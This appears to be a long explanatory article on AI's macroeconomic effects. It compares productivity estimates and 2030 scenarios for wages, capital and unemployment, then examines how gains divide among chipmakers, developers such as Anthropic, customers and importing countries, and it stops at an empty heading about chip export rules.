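Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, used the theorem to estimate AI's effect over ten years. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel applied the same formula in 2024 and got a result ten times as large. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets out their inputs, which multiply together to give the TFP gain:

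| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks exposed to AI, as a share of GDP | 20% | 60% |
| Share of those tasks that firms can profitably automate | 23% | 50% |
| Average cost saving | 27% | 40% |
| Labour share, adjusted for exposure to AI | 53.5% | 57% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |
| TFP gain per year | 0.07 points | 0.68 points |

Several inputs contribute to the gap. On a logarithmic scale, the share of exposed tasks accounts for nearly half of it, and the share of those tasks that firms can profitably automate accounts for another third. If Acemoglu accepted the 60% and kept his other numbers, his estimate would still be only 2% over ten years.

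Acemoglu's 20% is the most outdated of his inputs, because AI agents can now attempt much more of the work that people do on computers. The second input is harder to judge, since it depends on how quickly firms reorganise. A forum post, *contra acemoglu on ai*, makes the more basic objection that he claims to cover AI's whole effect on the economy but leaves out the most important channels. In the post's example, productivity growth could double if more fields of research came to rely on deep learning. Hulten's theorem can't capture this, because it measures a one-time rise in productivity, while better research would keep raising productivity every year.

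### Three scenarios for 2030

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, by the economists Anton Korinek, Charles Jones, Szymon Sacher, Tess Cotter and Peter McCrory, builds a larger model on the same theorem, adding wages, returns to capital, unemployment and research. The Anthropic Institute, Anthropic's research arm, published it in September 2026. The five economists state that the views are their own. Their employer has an interest in how people see AI's economic effects, but they publish all their equations and inputs, so anyone can change an assumption and see how the results change.

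They describe three scenarios and attach no probabilities to them. Each one combines assumptions about how much AI can do and how disruptive it is:

| Assumption for the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's human tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Diffusion (how often people use AI for those tasks) | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain when they do | 35% | 57% | 123% |
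| Share of AI use that is automation | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for each automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

The starting values for mid-2026 are 14% for affected tasks, estimated from how people use Anthropic's model Claude, and 10% for diffusion, based on Census Bureau surveys. Multiplied together, they imply that AI took part in about 1.4% of people's work. In the substantial scenario, this share reaches 12% three and a half years later, which requires growth of about 85% a year. In the extreme scenario, it reaches 30%, which requires growth of 140% a year.

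The productivity calculation for the substantial scenario multiplies four numbers:

TFP gain ≈ 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032, or about 3%

The 0.6 is the labour share of income, the 0.30 is the share of tasks that AI affects, and the 0.40 is its diffusion among those tasks. The 0.45 is the cost saving in logarithms, which means that the cost of a task falls by 36%, or that the same resources do 57% more. The exact solution is 0.029, which is lower than the formula's result because σ is 0.5 in the model, so tasks take a smaller share of spending as they get cheaper. The formula overstates the gain by about 11% here and about 18% in the extreme scenario.

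The MIT Stone Center converts the three results to annual rates of 0.12, 0.51 and 2.10 percentage points. Acemoglu's estimate is therefore a little below the modest scenario, and Aghion and Bunel's is somewhat above the substantial one.

### Output, wages and income in 2030

All the percentages below that have a plus or minus sign compare 2030 with the same year in an economy without AI.

| Result in 2030 | Without AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
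|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Average wage | – | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Wage in cognitive occupations | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wage in other occupations | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Total labour income | – | +0.6% | +1.4% | +0.5% |
| Total capital income | – | +3.1% | +18.9% | +81.4% |
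| Unemployment rate | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

GDP rises much more than TFP because firms build more machines, data centres and other capital. In the substantial scenario, TFP adds roughly 3 percentage points to GDP, a 13.8% larger capital stock adds about 5.5 points, and higher unemployment subtracts half a point.

The scenarios differ little until the end of 2027, so Korinek and colleagues consider today's small effects on the labour market compatible with either a modest future or the early stage of an extreme one.

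They also asked 10,980 US adults in August 2026 what they expect from AI and put each person's answers into the model. The median result for GDP in 2030 was 8.6% above the path without AI, close to the substantial scenario. The middle half of the results ran from 3% to 19%. People disagreed most about time savings. About 30% thought AI would save no time even on a task that suits it, while 49% expected it to cut the time by at least half.

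### Why the supply of capital decides who gains

Workers and owners of capital together receive everything a competitive economy produces, so if the same inputs produce 3% more, their pay per unit has to rise by 3% on average. This gives a second formula:

labour share × rise in wage + capital share × rise in rental price of capital ≈ TFP gain

The rental price is what an owner earns from a machine in a year, before allowing for wear. If investors can add machines freely, they keep doing so until the rental price returns to its usual level. The second term is then zero, and the whole gain goes to wages. In the substantial scenario, the wage would rise by 0.032/0.6, or a little over 5%.

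Automation also increases the demand for machines, and investors can't meet it overnight. In their main case, Korinek and colleagues assume that the capital stock grows by 3% for each 1% rise in the rental price. The rental price then ends up 4.6% higher. With a capital share of 0.4, this uses up 0.018 of the exact gain of 0.029, and the remaining 0.011 raises the wage by only 1.9%. (The table gives 2.1% because it includes unemployment and a small gain from research.)

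The response of capital, which they write as ε (epsilon), matters enough to change the direction of wages:

| Growth in capital for a 1% higher rental price (ε) | Average wage, substantial | Net return to capital, substantial | Average wage, extreme | Net return to capital, extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −1.6% | 7.6% | −9.2% | 10.3% |
| 3% (main case) | +2.1% | 7.0% | +9.7% | 8.3% |
| 6% | +3.7% | 6.8% | +18.3% | 7.5% |
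| Unlimited | +5.6% | 6.5% | +30.1% | 6.5% |

Nobody has measured ε for AI. The value of 3 is half of a long-run estimate that Korinek and colleagues derive from earlier research on household wealth. They admit that five years of saving at historical rates would imply a lower value. They chose 3 because much of the new capital is computing equipment, which investors worldwide can finance and companies can build in a year or two. But BIS reports growing bottlenecks in electricity, advanced chips and grid equipment. If these last until 2030, ε is probably below 3, and the wage figures in the main results are too optimistic.

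Wages also depend on how much AI saves on each task it takes over. When a firm automates a task, the task's whole wage bill goes to the owners of capital, even if the machine is only slightly cheaper than the worker. A small saving adds little to output but moves just as much income. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call this "so-so automation". Korinek and colleagues give an approximate value that ε has to exceed for the average wage to rise:

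[capital share − σ + automated share × ((1 − new tasks per automated task) / saving − (1 − σ))] / labour share

For the substantial scenario, the threshold is [0.4 − 0.5 + 0.75 × (0.75/0.45 − 0.5)] / 0.6, or about 1.3. If the saving were 0.10 instead of 0.45, the threshold would be 8.6, far above the main assumption, so wages would fall. AI that is only slightly cheaper than a worker is therefore worse for wages than AI that is much cheaper. The approximation is too favourable to workers when the changes are large. In the extreme scenario, it puts the threshold just below 1, but in the full simulation wages fall by 9% when ε is 1.

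Labour's share of income falls even when the whole gain goes to wages. In the extreme scenario with an unlimited supply of capital, wages are 30% higher but labour receives only 49% of income, because the capital stock is 82% larger and its owners earn the usual return on every additional machine. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* also finds higher wages and a lower labour share, using a different production function. In that model, wages would fall only if the elasticity of substitution (σ) between labour and AI were higher than existing estimates.

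### What the extreme scenario means for workers and owners

In the extreme scenario, GDP is almost a third higher and capital income is 81.4% higher. Total labour income is nearly unchanged, because the average wage is 9.7% higher but about 8% fewer people have jobs.

Most of that increase comes from capital that would not otherwise exist. The capital stock is 56% larger, and each unit earns about 16% more before depreciation. Someone who owned the same machines throughout would earn 16% more from them, and the rest of the increase would go to people who had saved and invested more. After depreciation, the annual return rises from 6.5% to 8.3%.

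The model divides workers into two groups by occupation, and the groups fare very differently. Cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office work) employ 62% of workers and are the only ones whose tasks AI affects. Other occupations, such as construction and food preparation, are the weak links that limit output. As the economy grows, firms need more of this work and bid up its pay.

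Displaced office workers would bring that pay down again if they could move into that work quickly. In the extreme scenario, however, an hour spent looking for work outside one's own group is only 4% as effective as an hour spent looking within it, compared with 17% in normal times. Cognitive employment falls by 21.5% from its mid-2026 level, and 17.9% of cognitive workers are unemployed.

The faster employers cut pay, the less of the damage appears as unemployment. Korinek and colleagues assume that cognitive workers' pay closes half of the gap each year to the level at which everyone would find work. If pay adjusted immediately, it would be 42% lower than without AI, but only 2.6% of cognitive workers would be unemployed. If it closed only a tenth of the gap each year, it would be 2.8% higher than without AI, but 24% of cognitive workers would be unemployed.

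The total gain is almost three times what cognitive workers lose. A transfer of about 9% of GDP, roughly what the United States spends on Social Security and Medicare, would restore their income and leave everyone else more than 20% better off. Compensation is much harder after so-so automation. To model this, Korinek and colleagues combine the reach and savings of the substantial scenario with the disruption of the extreme one and set ε to 1. GDP is then 7.2% higher, but compensating cognitive workers would take 84% of the gain.

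New kinds of work would also change these results. Korinek and colleagues cite estimates that new human tasks roughly kept pace with automation between 1947 and 1987, then appeared at about half its pace over the next 30 years. The extreme scenario includes no new tasks. In their equations without unemployment, the labour share in 2030 is about 55% if one new task appears for every two automated, and 45% if none appear. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) finds a similar sensitivity over a longer period, with the labour share settling at about 40% if automation brings no new tasks and about 60% if new tasks fully offset it.

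### What the scenarios leave out

The model stops in 2030 largely because it leaves out robots. AI in the model affects only cognitive tasks, so plumbers and cooks can only gain from it. Capable robots would add to output, but they would compete with the workers whose pay rises most in the table and take the jobs that displaced office workers move into in the model.

Research plays a very small part in the model. Korinek and colleagues assume that research spending is a fixed share of GDP, so a 5% gain in GDP raises research spending by 5%. If productivity had been growing by 1.00% a year, it would then grow by at most 1.05%. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6% larger in 2030 than it would be without AI. Better ideas don't improve AI in the model, so any speed-up from AI doing AI research has to be included in the assumed savings on tasks, and the model can't produce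 explosive growth. Korinek and colleagues call their estimate of research's effect a likely lower bound.

The model also treats all capital alike, with 5% wearing out each year. AI chips lose value much faster because newer ones do more for the same money. Owners would need a higher rental price to make up for that, and they would keep less of their 81% increase after replacing old equipment.

### The case against double-digit growth

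Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that AI could push growth to 10% or 15% a year. Moll and Imas consider rates above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest first considering how large the economy would become. Growth of 4.7% a year doubles an economy in 15 years, while growth of 16.6% a year makes it ten times as large. Anyone who finds a tenfold increase implausible should also doubt 16.6% growth.

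Moll and Imas accept that a standard textbook model can produce explosive growth, because replacing labour with machines removes the limit that a fixed number of workers sets. They argue that in practice five assumptions would all have to hold:

- Automation spreads quickly through the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the things that machines can make.
- Somebody buys the additional output, and firms invest to produce it.
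- Cyberattacks that use AI do not destroy much of the gain.
- AI automates research, and technology improves explosively.

The extreme scenario casts doubt on the claim that all five are necessary. It reaches 15% growth with almost no help from research and with AI involved in only 30% of human tasks. The growth comes from fast adoption. By the scenario's formulas, AI's share of tasks rises from about 17% to 30% in 2029 alone. Cognitive work is only 62% of the total, so the model could not sustain this pace for long without robots or ever larger savings. The requirements for a year or two of double-digit growth are therefore much weaker than those for a decade of it.

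Moll and Imas have bet that US GDP per person will grow by less than 15% in every year through 2033. They would lose the bet in 2029 under the extreme scenario, which assumes that AI's share of tasks grows more than twentyfold in three and a half years. That is very fast, given that most firms still have to reorganise around the technology.

### Who would buy the output?

In the Anthropic Institute's model, everything the economy can produce finds a buyer. Moll and Imas question this in their third assumption, and *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks* (Rungcharoenkitkul, 2026), a BIS working paper, builds a model around the possibility that demand falls short. In this model, automation moves income from workers, who spend most of what they earn, to investors, who put much of it into more AI. Investment becomes a growing share of output, while the consumer market it relies on to be profitable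 shrinks.

BIS explains how weak expected consumer spending could stop automation, even if the technology would let it continue. A firm pays to automate another task only if it expects enough sales to recover the cost. In this scenario, growth first rises, then falls below its old trend of 2% a year. The labour share declines, but less than it would under full automation.

Interest rates follow the same path, rising while AI makes investment more profitable, then falling below their original level as sales fall short of expectations. Owners of capital therefore gain at first and lose later, unlike in the Anthropic Institute's scenarios, where the return to capital is still rising in 2030.

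The outcome depends on how much AI profits rely on consumers, how quickly competition reduces those profits and how fast AI equipment becomes obsolete. BIS calls all three uncertain. Its simulations run to 2060, so they don't contradict a forecast of fast growth up to 2030.

Governments and central banks could also respond. Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, agree that a lower labour share can cause a slump, because workers spend a large part of their income. They find that a central bank can turn the slump into a boom by making borrowing cheaper, although AI also worsens the trade-off between inflation and employment in the short run. Cheaper borrowing helps more with temporarily weak demand than with the long-run problem in Rungcharoenkitkul's model, where income keeps moving to people who spend little of it.

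In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas also tried to construct models in which AI makes the economy shrink. He concludes that this probably won't happen because it requires extreme assumptions. Under milder ones, weak demand pushes growth towards the lower end of current forecasts. Even in the extreme scenario, total labour income is slightly higher, so workers could buy as much as before, but it is unclear who would buy the additional third of output.

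### If AI can do all the work

In the scenarios for 2030, people still do most tasks. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, asks what happens in the long run if AI can do every kind of work and the supply of computing power keeps growing. Restrepo has been a member of Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025.

He separates bottleneck work, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which doesn't. Producing energy and running logistics might be bottlenecks, while live performance and crafts might be supplementary. Machines eventually take part in all bottleneck work, because a fixed number of people would otherwise limit growth. People may keep doing some supplementary work indefinitely.

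Once machines can do every bottleneck task, a worker is worth the compute that her work saves. If all work is a bottleneck, output is

Y = A × (Q + H)

Q is the economy's stock of compute, H is the compute needed to do everything people do, and A is output per unit of compute. The contributions of people and machines to output now add together instead of multiplying.

Suppose that replacing one worker takes 10 units of compute and each unit produces $6,000 a year. The worker earns $60,000 a year, because that is what the replacement compute would cost. In an economy with 100 such workers, labour is equivalent to 1,000 units of compute (H = 1,000). If the economy also has 1,000 units of actual compute, labour receives half of all income. If compute grows to 99,000 units, output is 50 times as large, but the wage is still $60,000 and the labour share falls to 1%. As compute keeps growing, the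 share tends to zero.

Wages in supplementary work are also limited by the cost of the compute needed to replace the workers. If they earned more than that, firms would automate their jobs too.

In the Anthropic Institute's model, the whole productivity gain goes to wages when capital is unlimited, because some tasks always need people, who become scarcer relative to machines and so more valuable. In Restrepo's model, wages stop rising however much compute there is, because another machine can do whatever another person could.

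Restrepo also argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before. If their total pay fell below its old level, a small group of them could set up a zone without AI and produce in the old way. Their work would be worth more there than outside, so total output would rise. But a competitive economy already uses workers where they produce most, so total pay can't fall that far.

This argument fails if production also needs land, energy or something else in limited supply, because the zone would have to compete with AI companies for it. Restrepo acknowledges the problem but expects AI to expand the supply of many such resources. Trammell and Korinek are less certain, and find that wages under full automation may rise or fall, depending partly on how important natural resources are.

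A guarantee about total wages also does little for workers whose skills have lost their value. When machines learn the last task that only a certain group of workers could do, those workers lose the extra pay they earned for being scarce. If compute is scarce at that point, firms automate gradually and workers have time to move between tasks. But pay can drop suddenly if compute is plentiful and firms are only waiting for a better algorithm.

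Restrepo's figures imply that the labour share would not collapse as soon as AI could do everything. He puts the world's computing capacity at about 10^21 operations a second and the human brain's at 10^15 to 10^18. Matching eight billion brains would therefore require 8,000 to 8 million times today's capacity. If capacity grew 2.5-fold a year, as sales of AI chips recently have, that would take 10 to 17 years. Estimates based on how AI models work, rather than on brains, suggest that replacing a person takes far less compute, in which case the labour share would fall sooner.

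### Owning part of the capital

A labour share near zero would not make people poor if they owned capital. Restrepo suggests paying a universal income, or treating compute as a public resource and distributing what it earns. Imas proposes a sovereign wealth fund, a public investment fund that would give everyone a stake in capital. The fund would also help with the weak demand in Rungcharoenkitkul's model, because it would pay people who spend the money.

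In the extreme scenario, capital earns about 34% of GDP after depreciation, and compensating cognitive workers takes about 9%. Such a fund would therefore need to own roughly a quarter of the capital stock to pay this compensation every year without selling assets. It would gain much less if it waited to buy until investors expected the extreme scenario, because prices would already include much of the gain.

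## How the gains divide among suppliers, AI developers, customers and countries

Capital income from AI goes to many owners. When a law firm pays for a contract-drafting tool, the money passes from the software company that sells the tool to the developer of the model, then to a cloud company, a chip designer, a chip factory and the makers of memory and factory equipment. Each keeps some of it. The law firm and its clients also gain if the tool is worth more to them than it costs.

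### Why some firms keep more than others

Suppose a customer would pay up to $100 for a finished task. The chip time costs $10 to supply and the developer's other costs are $5, so doing the task creates a gain of $85. Who gets the gain depends on how many rivals each supplier has:

- With many chipmakers and many equally good developers, competition pushes the price down to $15 and the customer keeps the whole $85.
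- With one chipmaker and many developers, the chipmaker can charge $95 for the chip time, and the developers only cover their costs.
- With one developer and many chipmakers, the developer pays $10 for the chip time, charges the customer $100 and keeps the $85.

David Teece's *Profiting from Technological Innovation* (1986) explains why inventors often earn little from successful inventions. Bringing an invention to customers also takes things such as manufacturing, sales and repairs, which Teece called complementary assets. If rivals can easily copy the invention, most of the gain goes to whoever controls the complementary assets that are hard to obtain. The British company EMI introduced the CT scanner in the early 1970s but had little experience selling and servicing hospital equipment. General Electric had plenty, and EMI left the business within about eight years.

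Rivals can imitate a trained model fairly cheaply by distilling it, so a developer's position also depends on chips, data centres and access to customers. Some companies have all of these. *Global giants in the AI supply chain* (Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti, 2026) divides the industry into five layers: computing power, infrastructure, data tools, models and applications. In the early 2000s, the big listed US companies worked in about two layers on average. They now work in three or four.

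Owning one scarce input also helps a company charge more for another. *AI Value Capture* (Nishball, Patel and Cheang, 2026), a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis, found that small cloud companies can pay twice as much as the largest ones for the same Nvidia network switch. The small companies lack the engineers to build a network from other suppliers' parts, so they buy Nvidia's complete system.

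William Nordhaus estimated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) that innovators together captured only about 2.2% of the total value of innovation in the United States between 1948 and 2001. Most of the rest went to customers through lower prices. He also estimated that innovators at first keep about 7% of the gain, and that competition erodes that extra profit by about 20% a year.

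Nordhaus's figure is an average that he inferred from total business profits, so it is weak evidence about any one company. It is also a share of the value created, which can be many times what customers pay. A company with $1 billion of revenue and $500 million of profit would keep only 2% of that value if its product were worth $25 billion to society. AI companies could therefore make large profits while customers get nearly all of the benefit.

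### Revenue, gross margin, profit and rent

Revenue is what customers pay. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing the product, which for a model developer is mainly the compute used to answer customers' requests. Profit is what remains after also subtracting research, training, salaries and other costs. Rent is income above the minimum needed to keep an input available, so it excludes the ordinary return that investors require for their money and risk. Companies do not report rent, and some of it may go to scarce researchers as high pay.

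Anthropic's results for July to September 2026 show how far the reported measures can differ. The figures come from its amended share-sale filing, as reported by Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* and by Sacra, which researches private companies.

| Measure | Amount |
|---|---|
| Revenue | $17.0 billion |
| Revenue minus all compute and infrastructure | $7.1 billion |
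| Operating result | −$0.6 billion |
| Operating result without a donation charge | +$1.4 billion |
| Net result | −$23.3 billion |

The donation charge is a $2.0 billion non-cash cost of a donation-matching programme. The net loss is so large because the cost of Anthropic's notes that convert into shares, and of similar financing, rose by $21.9 billion on paper as the company's value increased, which used no cash. Operations brought in $6.6 billion of cash over the first nine months of the year.

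Accounting rules also complicate comparisons between developers. According to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, Anthropic counts the full price of sales through cloud companies as revenue and records the cloud company's cut as a selling expense, which gross margin excludes. Suppose a customer pays $100, the cloud company keeps $20 and compute costs $50. Anthropic's method gives a gross margin of 50%. A developer that counted only the $80 it receives as revenue would report 37.5% on the same sale.

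### The supply chain, layer by layer

The table shows full-year results for 2025, except for Nvidia and Anthropic, whose results are for their latest quarters. Nvidia's figures are from Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026).

| Layer | Main suppliers | Revenue and margin | What limits faster supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-making equipment | ASML alone for the most advanced lithography machines | ASML: €33 billion, gross margin 53% | Precision parts; ASML ships a few dozen of these machines a year |
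| Chip fabrication | TSMC, with Samsung and Intel well behind | TSMC: $122 billion, gross margin 60% | A new factory takes two to three years |
| Memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | SK Hynix: 97 trillion won, operating margin 49% | New factories |
| Chip design | Nvidia, then AMD and the cloud companies' own chips | Nvidia: $115.8 billion in a quarter, gross margin 75% | Fabrication and memory |
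| Cloud | Amazon, Microsoft, Google and many smaller firms | Amazon's cloud: $129 billion, operating margin 35% | Chips, power and about two years to build a large site |
| Models | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with others close behind | Anthropic: $17.0 billion in a quarter, operating margin −3% | Compute |
| Applications | Thousands of firms | Palantir: $4.5 billion, gross margin about 82% | Customers' readiness to reorganise |

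Gross margins are a poor way to compare rents between layers. ASML has no rival for its best lithography machines, yet its gross margin is lower than Palantir's because each machine contains thousands of expensive parts, while another copy of a program costs almost nothing. Palantir's large costs are for staff and sales, which gross margin leaves out. A sole supplier may also choose to charge less than it could.

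TSMC seems to be doing this. Nishball and colleagues expected demand for its 3-nanometre production lines to exceed their capacity in the second half of 2026. They think TSMC could raise prices considerably and that it is making a strategic error by not doing so. TSMC may have good reasons, since it has to keep a few very large customers for decades, and higher prices would encourage them to help Samsung or Intel catch up.

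Memory prices, by contrast, rose sixfold in a year, Nishball and colleagues report. Factories for DRAM, the main type of computer memory, were running at over 90% of capacity. Three companies dominate this market, so the number of competitors alone does not determine prices. Memory is closer to a standard commodity, and its price rises quickly when supply is short.

Power companies face local rivals and often have regulated prices, but some gained when data centres began to compete for electricity. Shares in Vistra, a US power producer, rose 265% in 2024. Most of that increase reflected profits that investors expected the company to earn in the future.

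Nvidia has few close rivals and controls much of the scarce supply of parts. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) reports that Nvidia's commitments to buy from suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion, which is more than three years of purchases at its latest rate of spending on production. The commitments give memory makers and factories a reason to expand, but leave fewer parts for anyone who wants to build a competing chip.

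### Chip firms and developers since 2023

Nishball and colleagues at SemiAnalysis argue that infrastructure suppliers captured all the value in AI from 2023 to 2025, while AI developers had poor margins. They say this reversed when AI agents began to work well in December 2025, and that developers are now capturing all the value. They estimate that Anthropic's gross margin on running its models rose from 38% to more than 70% by May 2026.

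Costs fell much faster than prices. On one openly available model, Nvidia's GB300 system produced about 17 times as many tokens per second as the older H100 at the same numerical precision, while the total cost of owning and running each chip was about 70% higher, so the cost per token fell by roughly 90%. Nvidia priced its next system, Vera Rubin, at $38.10 per watt, compared with $37.40 for the GB300, although Vera Rubin does more than twice as much work per watt. Nvidia could have charged for more of that improvement but didn't, so its customers gained.

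Anthropic's filings confirm that its financial position improved even after training costs, which gross margin excludes. Epoch AI cites press reports that put Anthropic's gross margin at 40% in 2025, on revenue of $4.5 billion. The resulting gross profit of $1.8 billion was less than half of what the company spent on research and training compute.

The filings give total compute and infrastructure spending, which covers training as well as serving customers:

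| Period | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Left over, as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to September 2025 | $2.5 billion | $4.4 billion | −72% |
| April to June 2026 | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | 52% |
| July to September 2026 | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | 42% |

SemiAnalysis's estimate is consistent with the figures for the second quarter of 2026. At a gross margin of 70%, serving customers would have cost Anthropic about $3.5 billion, leaving about $2.1 billion of the compute bill for research and training. PitchBook (2026), which did not yet have the public filing, estimated the gross margin for that quarter at 44%. That implies direct costs of about $6.5 billion, more than the whole compute bill. The true margin was probably well above 44%, unless Anthropic has large direct costs other than compute.

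Compute suppliers then took back some of the gain. Between the second and third quarters, Anthropic's revenue rose by $5.4 billion and its compute bill by $4.3 billion, so suppliers of compute and infrastructure received 80 cents of each additional dollar. About half of the bill, $5.0 billion, was for compute rented at short notice, which the filing says costs "significantly more" than capacity under multi-year contracts. If the premium was 50%, Anthropic paid about $1.7 billion extra, three times its operating loss. This is the result we would expect from the $85 example when demand for a developer's product exceeds the capacity of the chips it has reserved.

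Nvidia still earns far more than any developer. Its net income of $65.3 billion in the latest quarter was nearly four times Anthropic's revenue. The comparison somewhat exaggerates Nvidia's share of AI's value, because a chip sold this quarter will be used for several years, whereas Anthropic's revenue is for work already done. Cloud companies pay for most of the chips up front and bear much of the risk that customers won't need them. Even so, the claim that developers capture all the value was wrong, although SemiAnalysis was right that their margins had risen.

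The chip business may be near the peak of its margins. Nvidia expects revenue of about $130 billion next quarter with a gross margin of 71% to 72%, but that quarter has an extra week, so gross profit per week would stay at about $6.6 billion. Expensive memory is a likely reason it isn't growing, since SemiAnalysis describes memory as the main driver of the new system's cost. The biggest cloud companies, which buy 56% of Nvidia's data-centre products, also have alternatives, and several design their own chips.

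Developers have also taken on large fixed costs. AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) puts Anthropic's total commitments at $895.4 billion, with $70 billion due within 12 months. The $70 billion is about 1.8 times what the company would spend in a year at its third-quarter rate. Suppliers with contracts that Anthropic cannot cancel will be paid even if its revenue stops growing, so a slowdown would give them an even larger share of the gains.

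### What customers keep

In 2025, Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated how much US consumers benefit from generative AI by asking people how much they would have to be paid to give it up for a month. The average answer was $98, which across about 82 million users comes to $97 billion for 2024, after subtracting what they paid for the services. The main developers' US revenue from generative AI was about $7 billion that year, so consumers received more than 90% of the two amounts combined. Because most developers were losing money, their investors were paying for part of the consumers' gain.

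The $97 billion estimate depends on people knowing what a month without AI would be like, and many of them were using free versions. It also leaves out businesses, which buy most of the computing-intensive work. For businesses, price changes give a rough lower limit on the gains. Zhang and colleagues measured a 71% annual fall in quality-adjusted token prices. At that rate, a company that spent $100 on AI last year could buy AI of the same quality for $29 this year. Most buyers chose better models instead, which suggests that the improvement was worth at least the $71 they could have saved.

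Customers and developers can gain at the same time when costs fall quickly. In November 2025, Anthropic priced Opus 4.5, then its best model, at $5 per million tokens of input, a third of the price of earlier Opus models. Combining these prices with SemiAnalysis's gross margins gives a rough picture of how the gain was divided:

| Per million input tokens | Earlier Opus | Later Opus |
|---|---|---|
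| Price | $15.00 | $5.00 |
| Cost at a 38% and a 70% margin | $9.30 | $1.50 |
| Left for the developer | $5.70 | $3.50 |

The developer's margin nearly doubled, but it earned less on each token. Customers received the whole $7.80 fall in cost and another $2.20 besides. Total profit could still rise because they bought many more tokens. (The margins are averages for the company, so the figures for a particular model would differ.)

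Prices may fall more slowly from here. Nishball and colleagues believe that developers will keep their margins because cheaper open models are noticeably worse at real work and no leading developer has enough chips to serve the whole market. Anthropic announced one model, Mythos, at five times the price of Opus. Nishball and colleagues' own firm was spending almost $11 million a year on Claude and would have paid more, so the firm was keeping a large part of the gain. But it was an unusually enthusiastic customer and is a poor guide to the average one, and the chip shortage will support developers' margins only until supply catches up with demand.

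A business that uses AI may not keep its savings for long either. Suppose a law firm cuts its cost of preparing a contract from $60 to $30 while its rivals still spend $60. It can charge $59 and keep $29. Once the rivals have the same tool, competition pushes the price towards $30, and the clients gain instead. SemiAnalysis reports that AI helps it outcompete other research firms, an advantage it will lose when they catch up. A firm keeps more of the savings if it combines AI with something rivals cannot buy, such as its own records or a trusted brand, as Teece's argument would suggest.

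### Countries that supply AI and countries that import it

The 20 largest AI suppliers by market value all have their headquarters in the United States, China, Taiwan, South Korea or the Netherlands, according to Frost and colleagues, and the seven largest are American. At the end of 2025, the publicly traded suppliers among them made up 30% to 40% of stock market value in each of those places except China, where the share was about 10%. They accounted for 26% of investment by publicly traded non-financial companies in South Korea and 21% in the United States in 2024, but only 4% in the Netherlands.

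These shares do not measure each country's income from AI. The market values cover everything the companies do, including Apple's phones, and foreigners own much of the stock. A Dutch pension fund that holds Nvidia stock receives some of Nvidia's profits, and much of ASML's profit goes to shareholders outside the Netherlands. Wages and taxes are more likely than profits to stay in the country where a company operates.

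Most countries buy AI from abroad. Athey and Scott Morton (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, model such a country, with a single foreign supplier that charges a fixed access fee to each firm and a usage fee for each unit of output. Chatbot subscriptions and charges per token are real-world versions of the two fees. The country's real income with AI, relative to its income without it, is a product of three terms:

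(old unit cost / new unit cost)^α × (F / (F + φ))^(α/(σ−1)) × (national income with AI / without AI)

α is the share of spending that goes to products firms could make with AI. F is the fixed fee each firm pays at home, φ is the foreign access fee, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between competing products, which is above 1 here. The first term is the gain from cheaper production. The second is the loss when access fees reduce the number of firms and therefore the number of products. Fees paid abroad reduce the third term.

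Take α = 0.3 and σ = 5, with invented values for the rest:

| | Cheap AI | Expensive AI |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in unit cost, including the usage fee | 60% | 20% |
| Access fee, relative to F | None | Half |
| Change in national income | None | −7% |
| Change in real income | +32% | −4% |

In the second case, firms still adopt AI because it lowers their own costs, but the country as a whole is worse off. No firm takes into account that its payments leave the country, or that the workers it replaces push down wages elsewhere. (In the full model, the change in national income follows from the fees and from how workers move between jobs. Here it is an assumption.)

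AI can harm unskilled workers twice, first when it displaces them and again when the fee for using it rises. Firms that adopt AI stop employing unskilled workers, who crowd into other jobs and earn less. Athey and Scott Morton assume that firms either adopt AI completely or do without it, so a moderately higher fee brings no jobs back. It only makes products more expensive, so the workers' wages buy less. In many trade models, a higher price for AI would instead help these workers, because firms would hire some of them back. The "double harm" may also not occur if the other jobs need skilled and unskilled workers in nearly fixed proportions, because higher access fees may then raise unskilled pay.

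An AI supplier can raise its fees only until firms would do better by returning to human workers. It will usually charge close to that limit, and if a government caps one of its two fees, it can raise the other. Athey and Scott Morton therefore recommend regulating both fees and helping displaced workers move into jobs where they are productive, such as teaching and care. They also warn that limiting profits too strictly could discourage developers from improving AI.

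Assuming a single supplier is pessimistic today, because importers can choose among several American developers or run open Chinese models on rented chips. That competition would keep fees well below the limit in the model, although importers have much less choice when buying chips. Competition among developers could weaken if only one supplier adapted its products to a small country's language and laws, or if firms lost the skills they would need to work without AI.

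### When a country withholds chips: the US rule of November 2026

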